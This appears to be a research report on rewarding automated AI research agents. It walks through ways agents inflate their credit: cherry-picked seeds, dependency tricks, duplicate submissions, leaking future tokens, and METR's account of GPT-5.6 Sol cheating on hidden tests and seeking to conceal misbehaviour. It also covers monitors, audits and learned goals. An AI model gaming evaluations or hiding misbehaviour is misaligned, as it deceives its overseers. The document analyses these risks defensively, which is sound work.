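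For a laboratory, the late information is the successor's result. Suppose the laboratory has one small trial for a contribution and also the team reward from the successor. If neither is biased, the noise variance is about 13t² for the trial and 206t² for the team reward, so the best combination gives the team reward a weight of 6 per cent. The successor's result therefore adds very little about the individual contribution, and is more useful for checking whether a whole class of small-trial credits is too high.

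Comparing an agent with others is the usual way to remove shared luck in reinforcement learning. Holmström mentions that comparing people who work together can discourage cooperation or lead to collusion, and the same could happen with research agents. If a laboratory scores each agent against the average of the others, an agent that shares a useful bug fix raises that average and lowers its own relative score.

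### An attempt to train a model on research results

The most direct evidence comes from *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (January 2026). Si, Yang and colleagues built a system that uses a language model to turn plain-language research ideas into code, then trains a model with each idea's code. They reported using the results as the reward to train Qwen3-30B, an open language model, to propose better ideas.

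It worked on two tasks. In the pre-training task, ideas had to lower the validation loss of a 124-million-parameter model, starting from a version of the nanoGPT speedrun recipe. Each idea got 25 minutes of training on eight chips, and the reward was 1/loss. In the post-training task, ideas had to improve how a 1.5-billion-parameter model learns to solve mathematics problems, and the reward was its accuracy on a validation set. On both tasks, an idea that failed to run received a reward of zero. Before each update, the researchers tested a batch of 128 ideas for pre-training or 256 for post-training, and scored each idea against the batch average.

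| | Pre-training task | Post-training task |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per batch | 128 | 256 |
| Training epochs (one batch each) | 68 | 40 |
| Reward of the unchanged recipe | 0.307 | 0.480 |
| Average reward at the start | 0.194 | 0.253 |
| Average reward at the end | 0.246 | 0.343 |
| Trend in the best idea's reward | None | None |

The average reward rose on both tasks, so the model had learned something, but both averages still ended below the reward for leaving the recipe unchanged. The best idea in each batch got no better, and a laboratory cares far more about finding one excellent idea than about a higher average.

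On the pre-training task, the model mostly learned to repeat two simple ideas, replacing RMSNorm with the older LayerNorm and averaging the last checkpoints. These made up 51 of the 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 by the end. Switching to LayerNorm may even make the model worse, since Gundlach and colleagues measured a 1.09-fold gain from the reverse change, though in a different recipe. The model's reasoning before each idea also became much shorter. Ideas that followed longer reasoning more often failed to run, and Si and colleagues suspect that the model learned to avoid complicated ideas for this reason.

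### What the reward paid for

The form of the reward probably explains much of this. The unchanged pre-training recipe reaches a loss of 3.255. In a separate test, the best of 50 ideas from Claude 4.5 Opus reached 3.237, and this improvement adds

1/3.237 − 1/3.255 ≈ 0.0017

to the reward. Running without an error at the original loss adds 1/3.255, or about 0.31, which is 180 times as much. An idea as good as Opus's best would therefore earn less on average than a harmless one that was even 1 per cent more likely to run.

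The rise in the average reward from 0.194 to 0.246 fits this explanation. If every idea that ran had merely matched the original recipe, the first average would mean that 63 per cent of ideas ran, and the second would mean 80 per cent. Better ideas could account for little of the rise. The lowest loss in the study was 3.1407, and if all the working ideas had improved from 3.255 to that level, the average would have gone up by only 0.007 of the actual 0.052. Most of the rise must have come from fewer failed runs and fewer ideas that seriously damaged training. This is an inference from the figures, since Si and colleagues don't make this calculation or separate the two causes.

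Scoring each idea relative to its batch doesn't help. In a batch where 63 per cent of ideas run at about the original loss and the rest fail, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.15. An idea that leaves the loss unchanged scores 0.76 standard deviations above the average, and one that reaches a loss of 3.237 scores 0.78.

Seed noise produced a spread of 0.0013 in loss, or about 0.00012 in 1/loss, which is much less than the 0.0017 gain from a good idea. Much more variation came from whether the code ran, which depends on the model writing the code as well as the idea. On the post-training task, 84 per cent of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas ran when Sonnet wrote the code, but only 42 per cent of the same ideas ran when GPT-5 wrote it.

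A laboratory could instead reward only the improvement over the original recipe, and give zero to ideas that fail or make things worse. A failed idea and a harmless one would score the same, which removes the advantage of proposing safe ideas. But most rewards would be zero, so the model would learn only from the few batches with a real improvement. Si and colleagues don't report trying this. They tried showing the model earlier ideas and their results, rewarding longer reasoning, and penalizing ideas that resembled earlier ones. The length reward stopped the reasoning from shrinking and the penalty kept the ideas varied, but neither clearly improved results in the early epochs, and they stopped these runs early.

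The pre-training task offered favourable conditions for learning. Each of its roughly 8,700 rewards came from 25 minutes of training and measured the effect of a single idea on exactly what the researchers wanted to improve. A laboratory that produced nine successors a year, with 200 contributions to each, would need almost five years to collect as many credits from them, even if it could calculate every credit exactly. At a reliability of 0.07, it would need nearly 70 years to learn as much from the credits, and the system that made the early contributions would be obsolete long before then.

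### The case for weak rewards

Small trials are a much more promising source of rewards. One per cent of the computation for the final pre-training run in this report's example would be enough for about 17,000 trials of a billion-parameter model. If each idea and its baseline share a seed, and reliability is 0.43 as in the table above, the system would learn as much from those trials as from 7,000 exact scores for gains on small models. The team reward provides the equivalent of nine exact scores a year. Noise alone is therefore no reason to think a research system can't learn from credit estimated on small models.

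Pooling results from contributions of the same type strengthens weak rewards further. If a laboratory tests 100 data filters, each with noise of 0.0018, it can estimate their average gain to within about 0.0002, even though it can barely tell the filters apart. It can then move each filter's noisy score towards the average for its type, as in the corrections for the winner's curse. But pooling mainly shows which types of contribution to work on. If every filter got the average score for filters, the system would get no extra reward for finding a good one, and might settle on whichever was easiest to write, much as Qwen3-30B did.

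The strongest counterexample is evolutionary search, which Si and colleagues tried in the same study and which leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. The model proposes a batch of ideas, and the system tests them and puts the results into the next prompt. For part of each new batch, the model combines and varies the ideas that beat the original recipe. The rest must differ from earlier ideas. The share of variations starts at half and grows with each round.

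Within ten rounds, this search raised the best accuracy on the post-training task from 48.0 to 69.4 per cent, slightly above the 68.8 per cent achieved by the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same problem. On the pre-training task, it cut the time to reach a loss of 3.28 from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though the human record was then about 2.1 minutes. The best pre-training recipe combined several changes to the model's design with new settings and an average of recent checkpoints. Averaging checkpoints was one of the two ideas that Qwen3-30B kept repeating, so that model had found a useful idea but stopped trying additions to it.

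The search tested about 800 pre-training ideas per model, less than a tenth as many as reinforcement learning did. It also used much stronger models (Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5), so the comparison doesn't prove search is the better method. However, GPT-5 found better recipes through search than by proposing the same number of ideas without seeing any results, which shows the feedback helped. Opus kept improving in later rounds, while the other two models levelled off early.

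Search suits this problem because it needs the reward only to identify a few good ideas. A crash wastes one test, and the system doesn't have to avoid risky ideas to keep its average reward high. But what it learns is stored only in the record of past results. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a thesis that includes the same work, accordingly presents it as a search over training algorithms at the time of use. A laboratory that wants an agent to become a better researcher on new problems would still need a reward to train it on, and if that reward is 180 times as large for working code as for a good idea, the agent will mostly learn to write code that runs.

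## How can a research system inflate its own credit?

A research system can learn from noisy credit as long as the noise has nothing to do with its own behaviour. The reward for a contribution has three parts:

R = v(a) + b(a) + ε

Here a is everything the agent did, v is the contribution's true value, b is a systematic error that depends on the agent's behaviour, and ε is an error that averages to zero whatever the agent does. Seed noise in a trial that the laboratory runs itself is part of ε. More episodes average that noise away but don't reduce b. Training pushes up the sum of v and b, so if b is easier to raise than v, most of the apparent progress will be in b.

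An agent that can choose among noisy results turns ε into b. For example, it could add a worthless change to a tiny model, train it with several seeds and report only the best run. With the seed noise of 0.0013 assumed earlier, the loss would look 0.0007 better on average with two seeds, 0.0020 better with ten and 0.0033 better with a hundred. Ten runs would therefore earn four times as much credit as a real contribution worth 0.0005. The winner's curse causes a similar error in an honest laboratory, but the laboratory can estimate and subtract it. An agent rewarded for the result has a reason to make the error larger, for example by preferring short, erratic trials. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because training reinforces whatever behavior came before a high score.

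### Making other changes depend on one's own

Some kinds of credit gaming work even when every measurement is exact. In the earlier three-change example, the full recipe gained 9, and A, the step-size rule, had a credit of 4 by both leave-one-out and the Shapley value. Now suppose the agent that wrote A moves some settings that B and C need into A's file. The finished model is exactly the same, but B and C crash whenever someone removes A. If the laboratory counts a crashed change as one that does nothing, the gains become:

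| Changes present | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain before | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Gain after | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 9 |

Removing A now loses the whole gain, so its leave-one-out credit rises from 4 to 9. Its Shapley value rises to (4 + 4 + 5 + 9 + 7 + 9) / 6 = 6⅓. Because the Shapley values always add up to 9, A's increase lowers B's value from 3 to 0.83 and C's from 2 to 1.83.

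A reviewer could hardly tell this from good engineering, since programmers often move shared settings into one place. Averaging only over the orders that could happen would remove A's advantage, because A would have to come first and would get 4 every time. But agents would then have the opposite incentive, and would make their own changes depend on as many others as they could. If C's author makes C depend on A, C's credit rises from 2 to 3.67, and making it depend on B as well raises it to 4.

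A better reply is to repair the recipe before measuring it. Someone other than A's author removes A, puts the moved settings back, and trains the model with B and C. The gain is 5 again, and A's credit returns to 4. The laboratory has to decide how much repair to allow, because an hour is enough to undo a moved setting, while a month's work might produce a substitute for A and leave it with no credit. Leave-one-out needs at most one repair per contribution, whereas the 200 sampled orders described earlier involve up to 3,800 partial recipes, any of which might need repair.

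An agent can also inflate its credit without causing a crash, though to a lesser degree, by tuning the shared settings closely around its own change. An ablation that removes the change without retuning those settings then overstates the change's value. Retuning after each removal corrects this but takes many more runs.

### Submitting the same thing twice

*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) describes another weakness of the Shapley value, which is that a seller can increase its share by listing the same data more than once. If two sellers offer identical data, and either copy alone produces the full gain of 1, each seller gets ½. If one of them lists its data twice, there are three identical items worth ⅓ each, and that seller gets ⅔. With k extra copies, its share is (k + 1) / (k + 2), which approaches the whole gain as k grows. An agent could do the same by submitting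 extra copies of a bug fix that another agent has also submitted.

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, prove more generally that copying a contribution never lowers its owner's total Shapley credit in games with diminishing returns, where a contribution adds less when more of the others are present. With more copies, the total rises towards what the contribution would be worth alone. Only the first copy adds something in any order in which the contributions are added. With more copies, the first one tends to come earlier, when fewer other contributions are present and the marginal gain is larger.

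Training recipes don't always have diminishing returns. In the original three-change example, submitting B twice raises its owner's credit from 3 to 3.33, because B overlaps with A. Copying A leaves its owner's credit unchanged, and copying C lowers its owner's credit from 2 to 1.33, because C is worth more when it is added late. C's owner could instead raise their credit to 2.67 by splitting C into two halves that work only together. The halves earn no credit until both are in place, which tends to happen later in the order.

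The table gives the owner's total credit before and after each trick. It includes the Banzhaf value, which averages a contribution's marginal gain over all sets of the other contributions, weighting each set equally.

| Rule | A, when B and C need it | B, submitted twice | C, split in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 4 → 9 | 2 → 0 | 4 → 8 |
| Add-one-in | 4 → 4 | 4 → 8 | 0 → 0 |
| Order of merging (A, B, C) | 4 → 4 | 1 → 1 | 4 → 4 |
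| Shapley value | 4 → 6.33 | 3 → 3.33 | 2 → 2.67 |
| Banzhaf value | 4 → 6.25 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 |

Assigning credit by merge order withstands all three tricks, but an agent can still inflate its credit by choosing when to merge. B earns the most credit if merged first, and C earns the most if merged last. Agents would therefore rush changes that overlap with others' work and hold back changes that build on it, which would delay some of the most useful contributions.

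The Banzhaf value resists copying and splitting. Han and colleagues prove that one copy leaves the owner's total unchanged and that the total falls towards zero as the number of copies grows. Banzhaf credits don't generally add up to the total gain. This is a serious drawback in a market that has to pay out its revenue, but not for training rewards, which don't need to add up. Copying can still hurt others. When one of two agents with interchangeable fixes submits its fix twice, the three items get ¼ each, so that agent keeps its ½ while the other drops from ½ to ¼. If the laboratory scores agents against their average, copying therefore raises the copier's score.

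Agarwal and colleagues suggest multiplying each Shapley credit by

e^(−λ × total similarity to the other items)

so that similar items get less. With λ = 1, the seller who copies would get 0.09 in total instead of the 0.18 earned by listing the data once. The cost falls on honest people who happen to offer the same thing. The two original sellers would share 0.37 instead of 1, although neither of them copied anything. Some such loss is unavoidable in an anonymous market. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if a market can't tell which listings belong to the same seller, no rule can both resist copying and always pay out the full gain. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) takes a different route to the same protection, changing how the market measures the value of a group of participants instead of penalizing similar data.

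Unlike an anonymous market, a laboratory knows which agent submitted what, so it can treat repeated submissions from one agent as a single contribution. This helps less when thousands of agents run on the same model, since two of them may submit the same idea without any contact. Similarity is also harder to measure between programs than between datasets, because two programs can look different and do the same thing. Near-copies matter less if the credit rule already resists exact copies. Han and colleagues show that when each altered copy adds at most ε to a recipe that already contains another copy, the alterations increase the owner's credit by at most ε per item.

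Contributors can also inflate the attribution scores of their datasets. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) reports two ways of altering a dataset to raise the payment it earns. In tests on image classification and text generation, the first raised payments by at least 200 per cent. The second, which exploits the tendency of many attribution methods to give unusual examples a high score, raised them by 185 to 643 per cent. A laboratory could check a suspicious dataset by training small models with and without it, but the main benefit of attribution is avoiding those runs.

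### A lucky seed

The simplest case of gaming a measurement comes from Karpathy's autoresearch program. In the results chart Karpathy published with the program, the last improvement the agent kept was a change of random seed from 42 to 137. The new seed had produced a lower loss in one short run, and no rule prevented the agent from counting it as an improvement.

A different seed only gives the next model another draw from the same distribution. When Karpathy checked in a later session, seed 137 no longer helped, and a change to the learning-rate warm-up also failed to reproduce. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, quotes him calling such results "fragile."

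Fixing the seeds is the obvious remedy. Prime Intellect did so in its speedrun study because agents in earlier runs had found other ways to exploit noise, such as abusing the number of samples to pass the statistical test or stopping runs much too early. An agent that adds runs in ten equal batches, applies a 5 per cent test after each batch and stops as soon as it passes will get a worthless change accepted about 19 per cent of the time. Prime Intellect's requirement of exactly eight runs prevents this repeated testing.

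Fixed seeds stop an agent from choosing its seeds, but it can still choose a recipe that happens to score well on them. The error in an eight-run average is about 0.00046. If an agent tries 100 worthless variations and their errors are independent, the best will look about 0.0012 better than it is. To prevent this, the laboratory can retest the change on new seeds drawn after the agent has handed in its final code. Eight billion-parameter runs with the change and eight without it take about 1,300 chip-hours. Retesting 200 contributions would take roughly 270,000 chip-hours, or 0.2 per cent of the final pre-training run.

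Rerunning with fresh seeds won't catch an error that recurs in every run. For example, if an agent compares its change with a badly tuned baseline, the change will look just as good on new seeds. The laboratory has to choose the baseline itself and tune it as carefully as the agent tuned its recipe, which may take more computation than the confirmation runs.

### Seeing the answers

Some recurring errors inflate results much more than an agent could by choosing seeds. While Si and colleagues were developing their system for testing research ideas, models several times changed the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that draws on other tokens in the text, in a way that gave it access to future tokens. A language model with access to the next token doesn't need to predict it, so its loss falls without any improvement in its ability.

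Even a small leak would have dominated the rewards. If a leak revealed one token in a hundred, the loss would fall from 3.255 to about 3.22, a bigger improvement than Opus's best idea produced in the separate test. The leaks may well have been programming mistakes, but a reward computed from the loss would reinforce a mistake as strongly as a deliberate trick.

Si and colleagues responded by freezing all the evaluation settings and writing their own routine for the final validation, which gives the model one token at a time so it cannot look at future tokens. For the mathematics task, they kept the validation code in a separate file that the program writing the experiments could not read or change. However, evaluating one token at a time is slower than the usual method, which scores every token of a text in a single pass. A locked evaluation also excludes legitimate contributions that need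 a different evaluation, such as a model design that produces several tokens at once.

A poorly chosen measure can inflate credit even when the code is locked. On the mathematics task, the reward was the highest validation accuracy at any point during training, which favours recipes whose accuracy fluctuates. Suppose the program evaluates ten checkpoints and accuracy varies randomly around a constant level. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the best checkpoint will score about 1.5 points above that level on average, and if it is 3 points, about 4.6 above. An agent could therefore earn credit by making training less stable. Scoring the last checkpoint, or the average of the last few, would avoid this, though it would penalize a recipe that peaks early and could have been stopped there.

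### Wearing out the test

An agent that never sees the test questions can still learn about them from its scores. VentureBeat quotes a researcher who worried that so many autoresearch experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. If an agent tries 700 variations that make no real difference, and each score has an independent error of 1 point, the best will appear to gain about 3.1 points. Repeating the test with the same questions may show the same gain, because that variation suits those particular questions.

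Hidden test sets are the usual defense. In its study of automated weak-to-strong research, Anthropic always reported scores on questions held out from training. Each task had two such sets, one similar to the training data and one from a different distribution. For chat preferences, the second set came from different collections, so a method that had only adapted to the quirks of one collection would tend to do worse on it.

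A hidden test set becomes less reliable as agents receive scores from it, so the laboratory has to ration the scores or keep writing new questions. Rationing slows honest research, because an agent that gets one score a week can't use it to find out why an idea failed. New questions cost money, and scores on them aren't directly comparable with old ones, so the laboratory also has to retest the old recipe on the new questions.

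Agents may also attack the hidden set directly. METR (2026) found this in June when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time). In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR counts exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using methods that the task forbids as cheating, and it detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent program.

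The result depended mainly on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so it wasn't a neutral choice. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication under a confidentiality agreement, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

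A laboratory calculating credit would face the same choice. Counting a gamed result as a success rewards the gaming. If the laboratory counts it as a failure instead, it may deny credit to a change that also brings a real improvement, and it still rewards every case of gaming it misses. The best option is usually to close the loophole and rerun the trial, but the laboratory can do this only if it has noticed the problem.

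### A monitor that found nothing

Prime Intellect's study is more reassuring. Each agent worked in a sandbox, and a claim had to include the exact source code and all eight losses. For part of the study, a separate language model audited every run once an hour. After hundreds of reports with no cheating or sandbox escapes, Prime Intellect stopped the hourly audits and checked for cheating only when it reviewed progress or prepared the records for publication.

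GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models in this study. The contrast with METR's findings suggests that clear rules and a locked evaluation make a large difference, and METR thinks prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat. But the two tests used different tasks and agent programs, and Prime Intellect doesn't say how many of Sol's runs the monitor covered.

A clean record also doesn't rule out a low rate of cheating. If 300 independent reports contain no cases and the monitor never misses one, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the true rate is still about 1 per cent. If the monitor misses half of all cases, the limit is about 2 per cent. Reports about the same run aren't independent, so the real limit is higher. More importantly, nobody was training these agents on their speedrun results. An agent that doesn't look for loopholes in its first hundred runs might find one by accident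 in its ten-thousandth, and training on the results would then make the behaviour more common.

### How rare can an audit be?

Some checks, such as repairing a recipe for an ablation or having an expert read all the code, take too much work to apply to every contribution. The laboratory could instead choose contributions at random, audit them thoroughly and penalize those that fail.

Let gaming raise an agent's credit by g. The laboratory audits with probability p, and an audit always detects gaming. An agent that fails loses the extra credit and also pays a penalty F. Gaming then brings an average gain of (1 − p)g − pF, which is negative when

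p > g / (g + F)

In theory, a laboratory can audit as rarely as it likes if the penalty is large enough. If the penalty is 99 times the extra credit, auditing just over 1 per cent of contributions is enough. With 200 contributions, the laboratory could audit only one per successor if the penalty were a little more than 199 times the extra credit.

This breaks down when the audit is noisy. Suppose it detects gaming with probability d but also fails an honest contribution with probability α. When audits are rare, the penalty has to be about g / (pd) to deter gaming, and an honest agent then loses on average

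p × α × g / (pd) = gα / d

The audit rate p cancels, so auditing less often doesn't reduce how much honest agents lose to penalties on average. It does make the penalties fewer and larger, which makes the reward less reliable.

Suppose the laboratory wants to detect an inflated claim of 0.0005 by running eight fresh small trials with the change and eight without it. The noise in the measured gain is 0.00065. If the laboratory allows 5 per cent of honest contributions to fail this audit, the audit catches only 19 per cent of inflated ones. With an audit rate of 1 per cent, the penalty must be about 520 times the inflation to deter it, or 0.26 in loss. That is more than twice the total gain from all 200 contributions in the earlier example, and one honest contribution in 2,000 would receive this penalty. Even if the credits were otherwise exact, these mistaken penalties would reduce their reliability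 to about 0.007, hardly better than the team reward's 0.005.

Because audits are rare, the laboratory can make each one more precise. With 64 runs of each recipe and a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, reliability rises to about 0.25. Two such audits per successor would take about 21,000 chip-hours. The laboratory must also correct the original claims for the winner's curse before comparing them with the audit. Otherwise it will penalize honest agents whose early results were lucky.

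The laboratory can avoid penalties altogether by using the audit to correct the credit. If an agent claims a gain of x and the audit measures y, the laboratory pays

x + (y − x) / p

for an audited contribution and x for any other. The average payment is the average of y whatever the agent claims, so exaggeration earns nothing and honest agents lose nothing on average. Rare audits still add noise. With eight runs of each recipe and honest claims, reliability is 0.37 if the laboratory audits every contribution, 0.06 if it audits a tenth of them and 0.006 if it audits 1 per cent. Since fresh small trials for all 200 contributions take only 0.2 per cent of the computation for final pre-training, the laboratory should run them for every contribution and ignore the agent's own figures.

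Random audits with large penalties are better suited to violations that an auditor can establish beyond doubt, such as tampering with the evaluation code. These audits raise almost no false alarms, so the penalties hardly affect honest agents. But a research system learns about a penalty mainly by receiving it during training, whereas an employee can read about it and avoid it. At an audit rate of 1 per cent, training rewards an average of 99 violations before it penalises one.

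A large penalty can also obscure the differences between the other rewards in a batch. If one of 128 ideas receives a penalty 500 times the value of a good idea, and the training method divides every reward by the batch's standard deviation, the difference between a good idea and a useless one shrinks to about a fortieth of a standard deviation, so the system learns almost nothing from the other ideas. Capping penalties avoids this, but then the laboratory has to audit more often.

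Penalties for detected gaming also reward gaming that auditors can't detect. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, Sol tried to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's cheating was so easy to see, and credited OpenAI with not training against the model's written reasoning, since such training would reward the model for hiding its intentions. If a later model showed much less of this behaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection. A laboratory can reduce that risk by leaving at least one monitor's findings out of the reward and using them to repair the evaluation. However, some gaming the laboratory knows about will still be rewarded until the repair is ready.

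## What would a research system learn to pursue under each kind of reward?

Audits and locked evaluations limit how much unearned credit a research system can collect, but they don't determine what goals it learns in the process. Those goals will partly determine how the system behaves when a laboratory gives it work that nobody scores and access to the next model's recipe.

The concern is greatest when the reward depends on what later models achieve. An agent rewarded for an improvement five months away does better if it plans over five months, and its plans could include influencing other agents, the people who approve merges and the data that will train the successor. Training might then give the agent a goal beyond its assigned task, such as keeping its own changes in the recipe or making the successor resemble it. The evidence for this is indirect, consisting of small experiments on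 related effects and arguments about how training produces goals.

### Research as a collection of tasks

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that automated AI research doesn't need an agent with broad goals. He treats AI systems as products that provide services, and AI research as another set of services. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he calls research and development "a bunch of tasks to automate". One service might tune optimizers while another filters data. AI technology could then improve itself quickly through many separate systems, without any single system rewriting itself. Drexler calls the model partly prescriptive and says the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need more study.

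Whether a research service stays bounded in this way depends partly on its reward. A reward for lowering the loss in tonight's trial is settled tonight, while a reward for the successor's performance depends on everything that happens to the recipe until the successor is finished.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) explain how a system could acquire a goal that its developers didn't choose. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on some internal objective. Training is an optimizer whose objective is the reward, and it may produce a model that is also an optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer. The model's internal objective only has to give good results in training, so it can differ from the reward.

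One example is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in a maze. If every door in training is red, "go to the door" and "go to the red thing" earn the same reward. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when the agent meets a blue door. For a research system, "lower the loss in this trial", "make the next model better" and "get my changes merged" may earn almost the same reward in training. If so, the reward can't determine which goal the system learns.

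Hubinger and colleagues also give a simple model of when training would produce an optimizer. Suppose training can spend a total effort P on N kinds of task, each of which needs a different solution. It can spend f(x) on a general search procedure that contributes x to every task, and divide the rest equally. Each kind of task then gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x

If P is 100 and f(x) is x² (both invented here), the best x is 1 for two kinds of task and 10 for twenty. With twenty, the search procedure takes all the effort. Research projects differ a great deal, so by this argument a general research system is more likely to become an optimizer than one that only tunes learning rates. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest building many narrow AI services as one way to reduce the risk. They present the model as a sketch with questionable assumptions, and wrote in 2019 that systems at the time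 didn't produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

### Is the credit too weak to create such a goal?

Training on the successor's results, with a late team reward equivalent to about nine exact scores a year, would probably teach a system too little to give it any particular goal. But the system might still learn the goal "make the next model better" from training on small trials, because that goal also earns reward there. Nine scores a year would also be too few to correct a bad goal once the system had it.

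The argument also assumes that the laboratory learns about the system one contribution at a time. A trait that affects all of a system's contributions is much easier to detect in the successor's total improvement than in any single contribution. This matters for selection between generations.

### Do quick proxies only move the danger?

A laboratory that finds late credit too weak will probably reward something it can measure sooner. If the research system then learns an undesired goal, that goal will most likely be to score well on the measure. Qwen3-30B did a harmless version of this when it settled on two simple ideas that usually ran.

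Aiming at the proxy seems less dangerous than aiming at the successor. A system that aims only at tonight's validation loss has a reason to tamper with tonight's evaluation, but no reason to influence what the successor is like. However, it may apply the same goal where the stakes are higher. If it learned "make the measured loss low" rather than "improve the recipe", it could tamper with the evaluation used to decide whether the successor is safe to release.

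Proxies also soon become tied to the quality of successors, because a sensible laboratory checks which proxies led to good successors and drops the ones that didn't. It does the same with research systems, prompts and training methods. These decisions depend on long-term results even if every individual reward arrives within hours.

### Selection without credit for any contribution

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether this kind of selection can change what a system learns. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it weren't there, for instance because training ignores later rewards. They added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains several learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes every learner's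 settings.

In one of their tests, each learner plays a game against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gives half a point more reward on the current step, but cooperating raises the next reward by a whole point. The learners trained with REINFORCE on the current reward only, so they should have learned to defect, and without the outer loop they almost always did. With the outer loop and a large population, they often learned to cooperate. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per step and one that always defects gets −½, so when the outer loop copies the best performers, it spreads cooperation even though each learner's own training discourages it.

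This happened even when the outer loop compared learners on a single step. Krueger and colleagues think this is because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step earlier and is receiving the benefit. They found the same effect without an outer loop in Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards. Although the learner ignored future rewards, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs.

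In a second test, the learner had to predict two random numbers, and zero was the best guess for both. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other perfectly predictable at the next step. Learners under ordinary training did not exploit this, while learners in the outer loop often made a less accurate guess to make the next prediction easier.

They also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed both its users' interests and which users stayed. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, and its users changed faster. Compared with an ordinary recommender at the same accuracy, it changed users more when accuracy was above 60 per cent and less when it was below, which suggests that only fairly capable learners could exploit their influence over users.

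Similarly, a laboratory keeps the research systems and methods that led to the best successors. Suppose a trait raises the value of each contribution by a tenth of t, the spread of contributions' true values. Even with exact scores, detecting this would take about 1,600 contributions with the trait and 1,600 without it. But if all 200 contributions to a successor come from a system with the trait, the successor's total gain is 20t larger on average, while the random spread of each total is only about 14t. If two systems, one with the trait and one without, each built one successor from the same recipe, and the laboratory kept the system with the better result, it would keep the one with the trait 84 per cent of the time.

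Selection on results favours any trait that improves them, which could be careful testing, which the laboratory wants, or a lasting interest in what successors are like. Selection can therefore act without credit for single contributions, and this is the most serious of the three arguments about weak credit.

It is much less clear how strongly this effect would act in a laboratory. Each learner in the game had a single adjustable number, which the outer loop copied exactly. A laboratory usually trains a new base model from scratch, so a trait can pass to the successor only through data, environments and code that the old system produced. A laboratory also has few generations and few complete alternatives to compare. It chooses between prompts and fine-tuning methods far more often, but usually based on short-term results.

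Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. It moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its investment. This reduced cooperation to nearly the ordinary level in most versions of the game, but didn't work well in the news recommender. A laboratory with two model lines could similarly have each research system work on the other line's successor. But the laboratory would no longer be selecting good researchers if it judged each system by its own line, and the original incentive would return if it judged each system by the successor it had worked on.

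### Rewards that don't wait for the successor

These alternatives replace the successor's result with something available sooner:

| Reward | What replaces the successor's result | Who or what can be fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each step | A reviewer's forecast of how useful the step will be | The reviewer |
| Judged replication | A score for reproducing a published finding | The language model acting as judge |
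| Outcome predictor | A trained model's forecast of an experiment's result | The predictor, especially by unfamiliar proposals |
| Surrogate index | Early measurements, weighted by how well they forecast later ones | The measurements and the weights |

### Approving each step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a way to train an agent on long tasks without rewarding it for long-term results. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action at step i according to the sum

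rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ reduces the weight of later ones. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, works differently:

1. The agent takes a step, such as choosing a baseline.
2. An overseer estimates how useful that step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
3. Training reinforces the step according to its immediate reward plus this approval, and passes nothing back from later steps.

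Suppose a reviewer gives a well-tuned baseline a score of 0.8 and a careless one 0.6. A change then scores 0.2 when tested against the good baseline and 0.5 when tested against the careless one. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the totals, 1.0 and 1.1, so the agent learns to tune baselines carelessly. MONA compares only the baseline scores, 0.8 and 0.6, so the agent learns to tune them well. This works even if the reviewer doesn't recognize the trick, as long as the reviewer sees no merit in tuning a baseline carelessly.

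In the first of three environments used to test MONA, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program. It was rewarded if the program passed those tests. A language model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward was high but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better.

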